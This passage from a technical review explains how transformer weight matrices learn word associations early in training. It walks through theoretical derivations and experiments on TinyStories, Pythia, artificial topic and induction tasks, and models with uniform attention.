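The expression for the output matrix omits the heads' additions to $x_t$, which are very small at first. The quantity $g_{tj}$ measures how much token *j*'s contribution helps predict the correct next token, and $\bar g_t$ is its attention-weighted average over the visible tokens.

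Suppose all the weights start at zero. The output matrix *U* is a factor in the change to the value matrix $W_{VO}$, so $W_{VO}$ can't change while *U* is zero, when nothing a head adds to the vector affects the output. Both *U* and $W_{VO}$ are factors in the change to the query-key matrix, so it can't change while either is zero, because it makes no difference which tokens a head attends to if the head adds nothing or if what it adds doesn't affect the output.

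In step 1, only the output matrix $U$ changes. The model gives every token a probability of $1/|V|$, so the average of $x_t^\top r_t$ equals the bigram mapping $B$ defined earlier. After this step, $U = \eta B$.

**Step 2.** The value matrix can now change too. The attention scores are still all zero, so attention is uniform and every visible word gets an equal link to the next word, as in the earlier example of "fish in the pond". Averaging these links over the training text gives the context mapping $\Phi$, the table of which tokens tend to appear anywhere before which others. Its formula has a factor of 1/*k* because attention is uniform, and Snell and colleagues' count table for translation has a factor of 1/*L* for the same reason.

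The value matrix after this step is approximately $\eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top$. The factor $B^\top$ appears because the output matrix contains only bigram statistics so far. To make "pond" more likely, a head has to add a little of the words that "pond" usually follows, such as "the" or "big". The output matrix then raises the scores of words that tend to follow those. An earlier token therefore affects the scores through $\Phi^\top B^\top B$.

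The product $B^\top B$ is the interchangeability mapping, $\Sigma$. Leaving out the centering terms, its entry for tokens *i* and *j* is

$$\Sigma_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j) \sum_k P(k \text{ came before} \mid i)\; P(k \text{ came before} \mid j)$$

Two tokens are highly interchangeable in this sense when both are common and they tend to follow the same words. In the TinyStories collection, the tokens most interchangeable with "happy" include "sad", "excited", "scared" and "angry", and those most interchangeable with "they" include "she", "he" and "it". Words with opposite meanings can therefore be highly interchangeable.

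This mapping makes early associations imprecise. If "fish" raises the score for "pond", it should also somewhat raise the scores for other common words that appear in the same slot, such as "park", even if they have little to do with fish.

In step 3, the query-key matrix changes for the first time. An earlier token gains attention if its contribution helped the prediction more than the average visible token's did. Sun and Lu's rule for classifiers has the same form.

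In "fish in the pond", "fish" helps to predict "pond" after "the" more than "in" does, so the query-key entry for attending from "the" to "fish" rises slightly. Averaging these changes over the training text gives a table that Im and colleagues call *Q*. An entry of *Q* is large when an earlier token usually helps to predict what follows the current one, judged by the associations the model has already learned. The preferences for particular distances, *p*, also first change at this step, so the model starts favoring recent tokens only when it starts favoring particular words.

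The main part of each matrix after each step is:

| After step | Output matrix | Value matrix | Query-key matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\eta B$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $2\eta B$ | $\eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top$ | 0 |
| 3 | $3\eta B$ | $3\eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top$ | $2\eta^4 Q$ |
| *s* | $s\eta B$ | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top$ | $\left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4 Q$ |

The same formulas hold for every layer, so the layers of a three-layer model all learn the same table at first and become different only later.

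### How fast each matrix grows

The formulas become simpler when there are many small steps. The output matrix grows at a constant rate, so its coefficient is *x*. The value matrix grows in proportion to the output matrix, so its coefficient grows at a rate of *x* and reaches $x^2/2$. The query-key matrix grows in proportion to the product of the other two, at a rate of $x \cdot x^2/2$, and its coefficient reaches $x^4/8$:

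$$U \approx x\,B, \qquad W_{VO} \approx \frac{x^2}{2}\,\Phi^\top B^\top, \qquad W_{QK} \approx \frac{x^4}{8}\,Q$$

These are the leading terms when each matrix's growth is expanded in powers of *x*, meaning the largest part of each matrix early in training. At *x* = 0.02, the coefficients are 0.02 for the output matrix, 0.0002 for the value matrix and 0.00000002 for the query-key matrix. The second is 100 times smaller than the first, and the third is 10,000 times smaller than the second. The actual gaps are probably wider, because *Q* multiplies together more tables of small frequencies than *B* does.

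The gaps also close quickly, since $x^4$ grows much faster than *x*. If the formulas held for long enough, all three coefficients would equal 2 at *x* = 2. So the theory predicts that the query-key weights grow later, not that they stay small.

### What the proof establishes

A leading term is useful only if the rest of the matrix is smaller. Im and colleagues proved upper bounds on the Frobenius norm of the rest (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The proof covers values of *x* up to the smaller of $1/(12L)$ and $5/(8\sqrt{T})$, for a model with *L* layers and texts of *T* tokens. For three layers and 200 tokens, the largest value covered is 0.028. The table compares the error bounds with the coefficients at *x* = 0.02.

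| Matrix | Coefficient | Error bound | Bound divided by coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $x$ = 0.02 | $3x^2$ = 0.0012 | 0.06 |
| Value | $x^2/2$ = 0.0002 | $12x^3$ = 0.0001 | 0.48 |
| Query-key | $x^4/8$ = 0.00000002 | $13x^5T$ = 0.0000083 | 416 |

For the query-key matrix, the error bound is hundreds of times larger than the coefficient. Taking fewer steps does not solve this, because the version of the theorem for small random starting weights requires a learning rate of at least 1/*T*, which makes the bound at least 104 times the coefficient after any number of steps. If the weights start at exactly zero, the theorem has no minimum learning rate, and the bound becomes informative when the rate is extremely small.

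Even the first two rows are optimistic, because they assume the corpus tables have a norm of 1. The norm of *B* can't be larger than that, and it is much smaller in real text, where the probability is spread over thousands of word pairs. Smaller norms shrink the leading terms but not the bounds. The proof therefore gives limited support to the claim that the value matrix resembles $\Phi^\top B^\top$ and almost none to the claim that the query-key matrix resembles *Q*, so both claims depend mainly on measurements.

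However, the same bounds still show that attention stays nearly uniform. At *x* = 0.028, they limit every entry of the query-key matrix, and every distance preference, to less than 0.00005. With attention scores this small, every attention weight is within about 0.02% of 1/*k*. So throughout the period the theorem covers, the model effectively learns from a plain average of the visible tokens, whatever form the query-key matrix takes.

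With a learning rate of 0.005, that period lasts just five steps, and Im and colleagues acknowledge that the early features change the model's output only slightly.

### Measurements on simple stories

To test the formulas over a longer period, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories. They used 65,536 text samples and the same 3,000-word vocabulary as for their word tables. Each batch had 2,048 samples, so one epoch, or pass through the data, took 32 steps.

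They compared each learned matrix with its leading term using cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as a long vector and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In a second test, they used a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens that included fragments of words. Both tests used a learning rate of 0.005.

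| Matrix | Lowest similarity in 100 epochs, 3,000 words | Lowest similarity in 10 epochs, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| Value | 0.9992 | 0.9988 |
| Output | 0.9985 | 0.9979 |

The match is very close even after 100 epochs, or 3,200 steps, when *x* reaches 16, almost 600 times the theorem's limit. The query-key matrix matches its formula best, although the proof gives it the weakest guarantee. The error bounds evidently greatly overestimate the error for this model and text.

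Cosine similarity doesn't measure the overall magnitude of the matrices, so the test supports the formulas for what each matrix contains but doesn't check whether the matrices grow as *x*, $x^2/2$ and $x^4/8$. It also depends most on the largest entries, which belong mainly to common words. A similarity of 0.999 could therefore hide a poor match for rare words, possibly including many of those with the most distinctive associations.

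With a learning rate of 0.05, training went much further, and the loss fell from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. All the matrices still had a similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. Early word statistics thus remained a large part of the weights well after the model's predictions had begun to improve. But a loss of 5.35 is still high, equivalent to a perplexity of about 210, so the experiment does not show how much of this structure would remain in a model that writes coherent stories.

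### Removing the leading terms

A matrix can resemble its leading term without the model depending on that resemblance. To check for such dependence, Im and colleagues took the model trained at the larger rate and, from one matrix at a time, subtracted the part that pointed in the leading term's direction. They left everything else unchanged and measured the loss again without further training.

| Matrix changed | Loss |
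|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Query-key, layer 1 | 5.350 |
| Query-key, layer 2 | 5.352 |
| Query-key, layer 3 | 5.361 |
| Value, layer 1 | 6.192 |
| Value, layer 2 | 6.526 |
| Value, layer 3 | 6.520 |
| Output | 8.287 |

Removing the leading term from a query-key matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012, while removing it from a value matrix raised the loss by between 0.84 and 1.18. Without the output matrix's leading term, the model did worse than assigning every token equal probability. Together, these increases far exceed the 2.65 by which training reduced the loss, so they are not separate shares of what the model had learned. The matrices work in combination, and damaging one also makes the others less useful.

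The result suggests that this model relied heavily on what tokens contribute and very little on the early pattern of which tokens to attend to. The experiment did not test whether uniform attention would have served the model just as well. A matrix with a similarity of 0.7 to its leading term keeps about 71% of its norm after that term is subtracted, and one with a similarity of 0.9 keeps 44%, so the changed layer could still favor some tokens over others. It also kept its distance preferences, and the other two layers kept their whole query-key matrices. Im and colleagues did not set all the attention scores to zero in every layer, which would have made attention uniform, or train a model with uniform attention from the start.

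They attribute the result to the order of growth, since early in training the output matrix has the largest updates and the query-key matrices have the smallest. This explanation fits the pattern but does not follow directly from the theorem. After 3,200 steps at a rate of 0.05, *x* is 160. If the formulas still applied at that point, they would give the query-key matrix by far the largest coefficient. The small effect must therefore have some other immediate cause, such as the small size of *Q* or slower growth later in training.

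### Larger starting weights

The order of growth also depends on how small the initial weights are. For the TinyStories model at the lower learning rate, the theorem allows random initial weights with a standard deviation of at most about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. Ordinary transformers start with random weights many orders of magnitude larger. Their output matrices pass some of the prediction error back to the value weights from the first step, and the query-key weights can start growing before the others have grown.

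The starting size matters even more when the query and key matrices are separate, as they are in ordinary transformers. The gradient of each matrix contains the other as a factor, so when both are tiny, both change very slowly. If both were exactly zero, neither would ever change.

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, observed this kind of delay in a four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia from near-zero weights. Learning happened in two stages, and the value weights changed first. But the effect was sensitive to the starting weights and the learning rate, and they usually could not see two separate stages with common default settings.

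Other theoretical work finds the same order of stages, but partly assumes it. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes the value and MLP weights growing from small initial values while the query and key weights barely change, but its analysis of the next stage assumes that the query and key weights remain small. Han and Ghoshdastidar get the order from their training schedule, which keeps attention uniform for the first two phases. The derivation by Im and colleagues is stronger in this respect because all the weights train together.

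The optimizer may also matter. Most language models use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient can move about as fast as one with a large gradient. The query-key weights would still have no useful direction to move in until the model had learned some associations, but after that they would not have to grow 10,000 times more slowly than the value weights.

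### Comparison with Pythia

Im and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B to test whether the formulas describe an ordinary language model. This transformer has 1.4 billion parameters, 24 layers, 16 heads per layer, and MLPs, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Its token vectors have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so its weight matrices do not have one row per token, and the researchers could not compare them directly with word counts.

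They used an indirect method instead, feeding the model every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and recording the vectors that entered and left each layer. For each layer, they averaged the product of the query and key matrices over all the heads. They combined this average with the incoming vectors to produce a table with a row and a column for every token, like *Q*. They then calculated the similarity between every pair of rows in the table, did the same for *Q*, and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets of results. To test the formula for the value matrix, they compared the vectors leaving each layer with $\Phi^\top B^\top$ in the same way. The word counts came from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

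Early in training, the vectors leaving every layer matched the formula very closely, as did the query-key weights in every layer except the first. Counts from FineWeb, another collection of web text, gave very similar results. When Im and colleagues left out what each layer's MLP had added, the match for the outgoing vectors changed little except in the first layer. They suggest that early in training the MLPs may play a role similar to that of the value matrix, a role the theory assigns to attention alone.

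These results extend the claim about what the weights contain to a much more realistic model, but they don't show which weights changed first. The comparison doesn't measure the size of the weights or the attention patterns on real text. Its input is a single token, which can attend only to itself, so it doesn't test how the model divides attention among tokens. Pythia's query-key weights could match *Q* whether its attention was still almost uniform or already selective.

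The match weakened as training continued, starting in the earlier layers, but much of it remained at step 512, the last checkpoint compared. Im and colleagues interpret this drift as the model moving beyond simple associations to richer knowledge. The measurements show that the weights moved away from the early word statistics, but not what replaced them. Even this drift happened early, since step 512 is less than 1% of the way through Pythia's training.

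Within that period, the heads of a layer did not all change in the same way. Im and colleagues examined individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. The heads in layer 2 were slow to develop the predicted pattern. Those in layer 13 soon began to differ from one another, which suggests that heads start to specialize in the middle of the network.

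## Proofs and experiments on artificial text

Nobody has a complete list of the associations in ordinary English, so it is hard to tell whether a weight matrix has learned the right ones. Researchers who generate artificial text from their own rules know which words belong together and which earlier word each prediction depends on, so they can check every matrix against the correct answer. But the rules also determine what there is to learn. If a plain average of the visible words is enough for good predictions, a model with uniform attention will do well, and its success is only weak evidence about English.

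### Learning topics from a plain average

The artificial text in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* has topics but no grammar. Every word belongs to exactly one topic. To generate a document, a program picks a few topics at random and fills each position with a random word from one of them. If one topic is "fish, pond, net" and another is "bread, oven, flour", a document about both is a jumble of these six words. Word order carries no information, so a model can learn only bag-of-words statistics.

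The model has one attention layer and no residual path or MLP. It learns to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next word, so it attends to the whole document. Training selects 15% of the positions, and the model predicts their original words. Of these positions, 80% contain a mask symbol, 10% contain a random word and 10% keep the original word.

Li, Li and Risteski proved what such a model learns when its attention stays uniform. To make the proofs manageable, they used squared error as the loss and assumed that documents are long enough for every word of the chosen topics to appear exactly as often as expected.

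In one version, only the embeddings train. The model uses the same embeddings to read words and to score its predictions, so the dot product of two embeddings determines how much a visible word raises the score of another. At the lowest loss, a word's average dot product with the words of its own topic, including itself, exceeds its average with the words of any other topic by

$$\frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{1}{1-(1-p_c)\,p_m}$$

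where $v$ is the number of words per topic, $p_m$ is the share of positions that training selects (0.15), and $p_c$ is the share of these that still show the original word (0.1). With ten words per topic, the difference is 0.116.

This result is limited because it only concerns averages. Embeddings that link each word only to itself also satisfy it, and they reach the lowest loss too. In an infinitely long document, the visible words already occur in the right proportions, so the model can copy them.

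The other version gives clearer evidence of associations between different words. It uses one-hot embeddings, trains only the value matrix, and adds a small penalty on large weights to the loss. This penalty is smaller when a link is spread evenly over a topic than when it is concentrated on one word. As a result, a visible word raises the scores of all the words in its topic equally, so "fish" supports "pond" as strongly as it supports another "fish". For ten topics of ten words, the formulas give an entry of 0.108 for two words of the same topic and −0.008 for two words of different topics.

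In experiments on finite documents, the loss was only slightly higher when the query-key weights stayed at zero than when all the attention weights trained together. Selective attention therefore adds little to a plain average for this kind of text.

### What selection adds to topics

Li, Li and Risteski then fixed the value matrix at this solution and calculated the best attention weights. They assumed that each document covers many topics, but only a small fraction of all topics. With these weights, a word in a document with $\tau$ topics attends, on average, at least about $0.58(\tau-1)$ times as much to words of its own topic as to words of other topics. With 11 topics, that is roughly six times.

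Uniform attention mixes all the document's topics. At a position that shows "fish", attending more to other words about fish can improve the prediction by concentrating it on the right topic. A position that shows the mask symbol contains no information about its topic, so its attention cannot favor one. In this proof, the benefit therefore comes from the 10% of selected positions that still show their original word. Another 10% show a random word, and attending to that word's topic is usually a mistake, which sets an upper limit on how selective attention should be.

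When the value and query-key weights were trained together, the attention pattern depended on the kind of value matrix the run produced. The table shows average attention weights for two sets of runs with the same optimizer and learning rate.

| What the value matrix links | Attention to the same word elsewhere | Attention to other words of the topic | Attention to words of other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
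| Each word to its whole topic | 0.0081 | 0.0100 | 0.0071 |
| Each word mostly to itself | 0.0918 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |

In the bottom-row runs, words attended less to other words in their topic than to unrelated words. Both cases used the same kind of text, so the attention pattern reflected what the value matrix had learned, not just the structure of the text.

To check the theory on natural language, the researchers examined five trained models that read text in both directions. They used a standard statistical method to find 100 topics in Wikipedia and compared words typical of a single topic. In BERT, ALBERT, BART and RoBERTa, attention between words of the same topic was 1.2 to 1.4 times as high as between words of different topics. The ratio was about 2 in ELECTRA and 1.00 in a BERT model with random weights. Embeddings were also more similar within topics than across them, by a factor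 ranging from 1.1 in BERT to 7.7 in ELECTRA.

Attention and embeddings in BERT seem to capture somewhat different relations between words. Attention was higher between the word pairs that occur together most often in Wikipedia than between pairs from the same topic (0.0075 against 0.0066), but same-topic pairs had more similar embeddings (0.47 against 0.32). These figures come from a fully trained model, so they are not evidence about whether the embeddings or the attention patterns developed first.

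### Pairs that hold in only one text

The topics above are the same in every document, so a model can store them in its weights. But it has to look up a new name, such as "Mira Tolvane", in the text. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied a task that requires both abilities. Each sequence in the task has 256 characters, and most of the characters follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare. However, a few trigger characters each have a partner that always comes after them, and new partners are chosen for every sequence. For example, "k" might follow every "t" in one sequence, and "m" in the next.

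Once such a pair has appeared in a sequence, a model can predict the partner with certainty, but only by finding it earlier in the sequence. A two-layer transformer formed an induction head and was right more than 99% of the time when the triggers stayed the same throughout training and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer was right about 55% of the time.

To follow each matrix during training, Bietti and colleagues treated it as an associative memory, a store of pairs of vectors:

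$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, u_i^\top v_j$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector for an input $i$, $v_j$ is the vector for an output $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. As in Snell and colleagues' simplified model, the vectors are random and nearly perpendicular, so $u_i W v_j^\top$ is close to $\alpha_{ij}$ and a researcher can read individual links from the matrix. Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and some other weights at random values, so they always knew which vector stood for which character. They measured how often each matrix gave its highest score to the correct output.

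In one experiment, the researchers trained the model only to predict partners and froze chosen matrices for the first 300 steps. Training the query-key matrices achieved nothing while the second head's output weights were frozen. But when the query-key matrices were frozen at random values, which made attention nearly uniform, the output weights still learned the correct links. The model's predictions stayed poor until the query-key matrices were trained too.

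The output weights learned that a "k" earlier in the sequence makes another "k" more likely. They could not have learned that "k" follows "t", because that pairing changes from one sequence to the next. A plain average is enough to reveal the link between an earlier "k" and a later one, because by the time a trigger appears again, its partner is certain to be somewhere in the sequence, while other characters appear only as often as usual.

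Once a visible "k" raises the probability of "k", attending to the right character improves predictions, which lets the two query-key matrices form the induction head. Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient descent steps can build this head if data are unlimited and the vectors have enough dimensions. The steps train the output weights, the second head's query-key matrix and the first head's query-key matrix, in that order. Because the proof imposes this order, the evidence that the output weights must come first is from the freezing experiment. The order of the two query-key matrices is less strict. The second head's matrix was easier to learn first, but training both together seemed to work better, possibly because progress in one helps the other.

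When all the trainable matrices were trained at once, including one used in place of an MLP, the model learned the Shakespeare bigrams quickly. The second head's output weights also improved early, but the model became good at predicting partners much later. The delay depended on the text. Having few triggers, or only rare ones, seemed to slow learning in the output weights, while triggers that varied between sequences seemed to slow it in the query-key matrices, which had to learn to match more characters.

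### From frequent words to distinctive ones

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Scan and Snap* which words attention selects if it becomes selective after the first associations have formed. They studied a one-layer transformer with very long texts and no information about word order. Suppose that either "pond" or "oven" can follow "the". "Fish" and "frog" occur only in texts where the next word is "pond", "flour" occurs only before "oven", and "warm" occurs before both. Tian and colleagues call words like "fish" distinct and words like "warm" common.

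At the start, every position gets equal attention, so the total attention on a word depends only on how often it occurs. Tian and colleagues proved that training then raises the attention scores of distinct words. Training also lowers the score of a common word if there is only one. With several common words, this result holds only under further conditions.

Distinct words also compete with each other, and frequent ones win. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the frequencies of two distinct words that predict the same next word, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their total attention weights, then

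$$\left(\frac{c_1}{c_2}\right)^2 - 1 = \left[\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^2 - 1\right] e^{2z_1}$$

where $z_1$ is how much the attention score of word 1 has risen. For example, if "fish" is twice as common as "frog" in texts about ponds, it begins with twice as much attention. When its score has risen by 1, the right-hand side is 3 × 7.4 = 22, and "fish" has 4.8 times as much attention as "frog".

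This competition slows sharply before one word has all the attention. With *K* possible next words and a vocabulary of *M* words, the slowdown comes after about $2K \ln M / \eta_Y$ steps, where $\eta_Y$ is the learning rate of the decoder, the part of the model that turns the averaged words into a prediction. By then the predictions are nearly right, so little error remains to change the attention scores.

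A decoder that learns faster therefore leaves attention less selective. Tian and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with two possible next words. When they made the decoder's learning rate ten times that of the attention layer, training converged faster, but attention was spread more evenly than with equal rates. In this model at least, attention has less need to be selective when the decoder has learned good associations.

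The proof assumes that the decoder learns much faster than the attention layer. The equations do imply some delay in the attention layer's learning, for the same reason as in the model of Im and colleagues, where all the weights had the same learning rate. But Tian and colleagues go further and treat attention as constant while the decoder learns. In larger simulations, the predicted link between a faster decoder and more even attention appeared only when the decoder's learning rate was more than about twice the attention layer's.

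They also trained ordinary one-layer and three-layer transformers on WikiText. Attention in the lowest layer became concentrated on fewer words and then almost stopped changing, although the learning rate was constant. This result fits the theory's account of how attention develops, but the experiment doesn't test whether the decoder learned first.

### Why bigrams end up in the MLP

Transformers have another place to store associations, the MLP. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) added noise to the partner task to study how a model divides the work between attention and the MLP. The trigger's partner followed it only half the time. The rest of the time, a generic token followed, the same one in every sequence. This token is like "the" after "in", a safe guess whatever the text is about.

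The trained two-layer model correctly gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5. But when the researchers removed the second layer's MLP without retraining the model, it predicted the correct partner with a probability of about 0.98. The MLP had stored the link from the trigger to the generic token, and attention supplied the partner. The second layer's attention put more weight on triggers followed by the partner and little on those followed by the generic token. The model had learned the generic token within a few training steps and the partner much later.

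Chen and colleagues attribute this division to gradient noise. They analyzed one training step from zero weights in a simpler model with one attention layer and a linear layer in place of the MLP. The table shows how far this step raises the generic token's score above all others. *N* is the number of ordinary tokens, *T* is the sequence length, *m* is the number of training sequences, and $\alpha$ is how often the generic token follows the trigger. The table omits constants and logarithms from the errors, and the learning rate from each row.

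| Weights | Expected lead of the generic token | Size of the random error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | $\alpha$ | $\sqrt{1/m}$ |
| Value matrix | about $\alpha/N$ | $\sqrt{(1/TN + 1/N^2)/m} + 1/m$ |

The linear layer needs only a modest number of training sequences, almost regardless of vocabulary size, while the value matrix needs roughly *N*. This is because the linear layer receives the trigger directly, and every training sequence links the trigger either to the same generic token or to a partner that varies. The value matrix receives an average of the whole sequence, whose tokens are mostly there by chance. Raising the value matrix's learning rate doesn't help, because the error grows along with the lead.

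Once the linear layer predicts the generic token, the remaining errors are in predicting the partner. Chen and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a value matrix that already holds the right links, the next training step makes attention favor positions just after a trigger. Among these, attention favors those containing a possible partner over those containing the generic token.

Attention can store the generic token when a model has no MLPs. In such a model, the value matrix learned both kinds of prediction, with the generic link in a weak component that the researchers could remove separately. They proved this separation for a simplified memory with two ordinary tokens. So the generic link usually ends up in the MLP because the MLP's weights learn it faster, not because attention can't represent it.

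To test whether the same division of roles occurs in language models, the researchers kept only the strongest components of selected MLP matrices in Pythia-1B. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", this lowered the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised the probability of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30. In a test of 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", the correct name went from 2.3 times as likely as "the" to 12.3 times as likely.

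However, the same treatment had mixed effects on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 46.1% when the prompt contained one worked example, but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.8% with the usual eight. The MLP matrices evidently contain useful information as well as unhelpful guesses.

Chen and colleagues reserve the term "distributional association" for predictions that depend only on the last token, and they count predicting "Spain" after "Madrid is located in" as reasoning from context. But "Madrid" and "Spain" also appear together throughout the training text, and a model with uniform attention could learn to link them. Chen and colleagues' results help explain why the MLP learns bigrams, but they don't show that associations between more distant words require selective attention.

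### How much the two stages overlap

Several of these proofs assume that the parts of the model are trained one at a time or that one part learns faster than the others. Wu and colleagues also train one part at a time in their proof for text classifiers. After the first step, which links the word embeddings to the labels, they freeze the embeddings and train only the vector that determines attention.

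The conditions of their main theorem are also extreme. For just ten texts of ten words each, it requires embeddings with more than $10^{89}$ dimensions. Their experiments on IMDB and Yelp reviews, in which all the embeddings trained together, are more convincing. In the finished models, words that occurred mostly with one label had both a stronger effect on the prediction and a higher attention score. This matches the outcome the theory predicts, but not necessarily the predicted order of learning.

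Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analyzed what happens when both parts train at once. Their task uses sequences of *T* random vectors with *d* dimensions each. The correct output depends only on the last vector, which the model has to multiply by the right matrix. The model has one trainable attention score per position and one weight matrix. Let *w* measure how far the matrix has moved in the right direction, and let $\Delta$ be the last position's lead in attention score. Near the start of training,

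$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+\Delta}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

Both quantities start at zero, so *w* has to grow first, and then each speeds up the other's growth. Solving the equations gives $w = \sinh(s)$ and $\Delta = \cosh(s) - 1$, where $s = t/(T\sqrt{d})$. With 64 dimensions, *w* has to reach 8 once attention is fully on the last position.

| Time *s* | Progress of the matrix, *w* | Lead in attention score, $\Delta$ | Attention to the last position, relative to the start |
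|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1.005 times |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 1.7 times |

At *s* = 1, the matrix is only about 15% of the way to its final value, but the last position already gets 1.7 times its original attention. These early-training equations are approximate by then, but they show that the matrix develops ahead of attention only briefly before the two develop together.

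Zucchet and colleagues also found that the loss stays almost flat for a time roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$ before dropping suddenly. Long sequences delay learning because the relevant vector makes up only 1/*T* of a uniform average. Repeating that vector several times in a sequence shortens the delay by about the same factor. In a standard two-layer transformer trained with Adam, longer sequences also lengthened the flat period and repetition shortened it, though not in exactly these proportions. Plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam.

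A model can learn a lot while its loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the remainder when the sum of each neighboring pair is divided by 17. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the model's attention moved steadily toward the correct pairs of numbers.

They then tested whether attention was holding the model back. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start sped up training, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 slowed training down. When they gave a new model the trained attention pattern, by copying the trained embeddings and query-key weights, the flat period disappeared. Copying only the trained MLP, or only the embeddings and output layer, did not remove it.

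On this task, selection was clearly the bottleneck. But the experiment doesn't show that attention developed before the value weights, because Gopalani and Hu tracked the attention pattern but not how those weights developed. The task also has almost no associations to learn. The numbers run from 1 to 16, so one number of a pair on its own leaves 16 equally likely answers. The task resembles the copying task that Snell and colleagues' LSTMs often failed to learn, in which word counts carried no information about which words matched.

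## Language models trained with fixed or simplified attention

Researchers can design artificial text in which a plain average of the words is either enough for good predictions or useless. Ordinary text requires some predictions that can be made from an average and others that depend on selecting particular words, in unknown proportions. To find out how much of ordinary text a language model can learn without this selection, researchers have restricted attention in several ways and trained models on Wikipedia, news articles and web pages.

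### What stacked averages can compute

One layer of uniform attention ignores the order of the words it averages. Two layers do not, because the second layer averages vectors that are already averages. In a text of three tokens, the first layer gives position 1 only token 1, position 2 half of each of the first two tokens, and position 3 a third of each of the three. The second layer then averages these results at position 3, so the tokens end up with the weights

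$$\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{11}{18}\approx 0.61, \qquad \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{5}{18}\approx 0.28, \qquad \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac19\approx 0.11$$

"Fish" therefore contributes more than twice as much at "the" in "fish in the" as in "in fish the", although neither layer gives any word more weight than another.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the weights for any number of layers. In a long text, let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the distance from the start to the current token. After *H* layers of plain averaging, the token's weight, relative to an equal share, is

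$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

When each layer averages over the text so far, the first tenth of the text receives 10% of the weight with one layer, 33% with two, 60% with three and 97% with six. With many layers, the opening would receive almost all the weight. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, influence shifts exponentially toward the first token as the number of layers grows.

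The residual path prevents this collapse because it carries each token's own vector past the averaging. If each layer keeps half of the incoming vector and takes the other half from the average, the weights in the three-token example become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The current token now has the most weight and the middle one the least. Chowdhury measured the same pattern in an untrained version of the language model Qwen2 with 24 layers and 500 million parameters. Attention is almost uniform before training, and the formula's ranking of positions by influence in a 2,048-token text had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured ranking. Ordinary transformers therefore start training with roughly this pattern.

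Training can also adjust how much each layer's average counts. Let *M* be the averaging step, *X* the token vectors, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the combined value and output weights of two layers. Without MLPs or layer normalization, the second layer's result is

$$X + MX\,(V_1+V_2) + M^2X\,V_1V_2$$

The model can therefore learn separate contributions for the text averaged once and the text averaged twice. Suppose that $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the numbers 2.41 and −0.41, which have a sum of 2 and a product of about −1. Leaving aside the residual copy of the current token, the weights on the three tokens, from earliest to latest, are then 0.06, 0.39 and 0.56, so this model gives more weight to recent tokens.

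The effect is weak in longer texts. With the same numbers, the most recent tokens in a 1,000-token text get weights of about 0.002 each, only twice their weight in a plain average. A few uniform layers can encode roughly where in a text a word appeared, but they cannot single out the word just before the current one.

### Models with exactly uniform attention

The most direct experiment would be to train a transformer on ordinary text with uniform attention in every layer and then measure how much "fish" raises the probability of "pond". Snell and colleagues did the equivalent for LSTMs, but no one seems to have published such an experiment for a transformer language model.

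*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a very small transformer with exactly uniform attention. The researchers set its key weights to zero, which makes every attention score zero, and fixed the embeddings and output matrix so that only the value matrix could learn. Starting from zero, the value matrix developed a clear block structure, in which groups of tokens affected the output scores of other groups. The experiment confirms that gradient descent can build associations from plain averages in a transformer. But the model has one head and learned an artificial task, so it provides little information about ordinary text.

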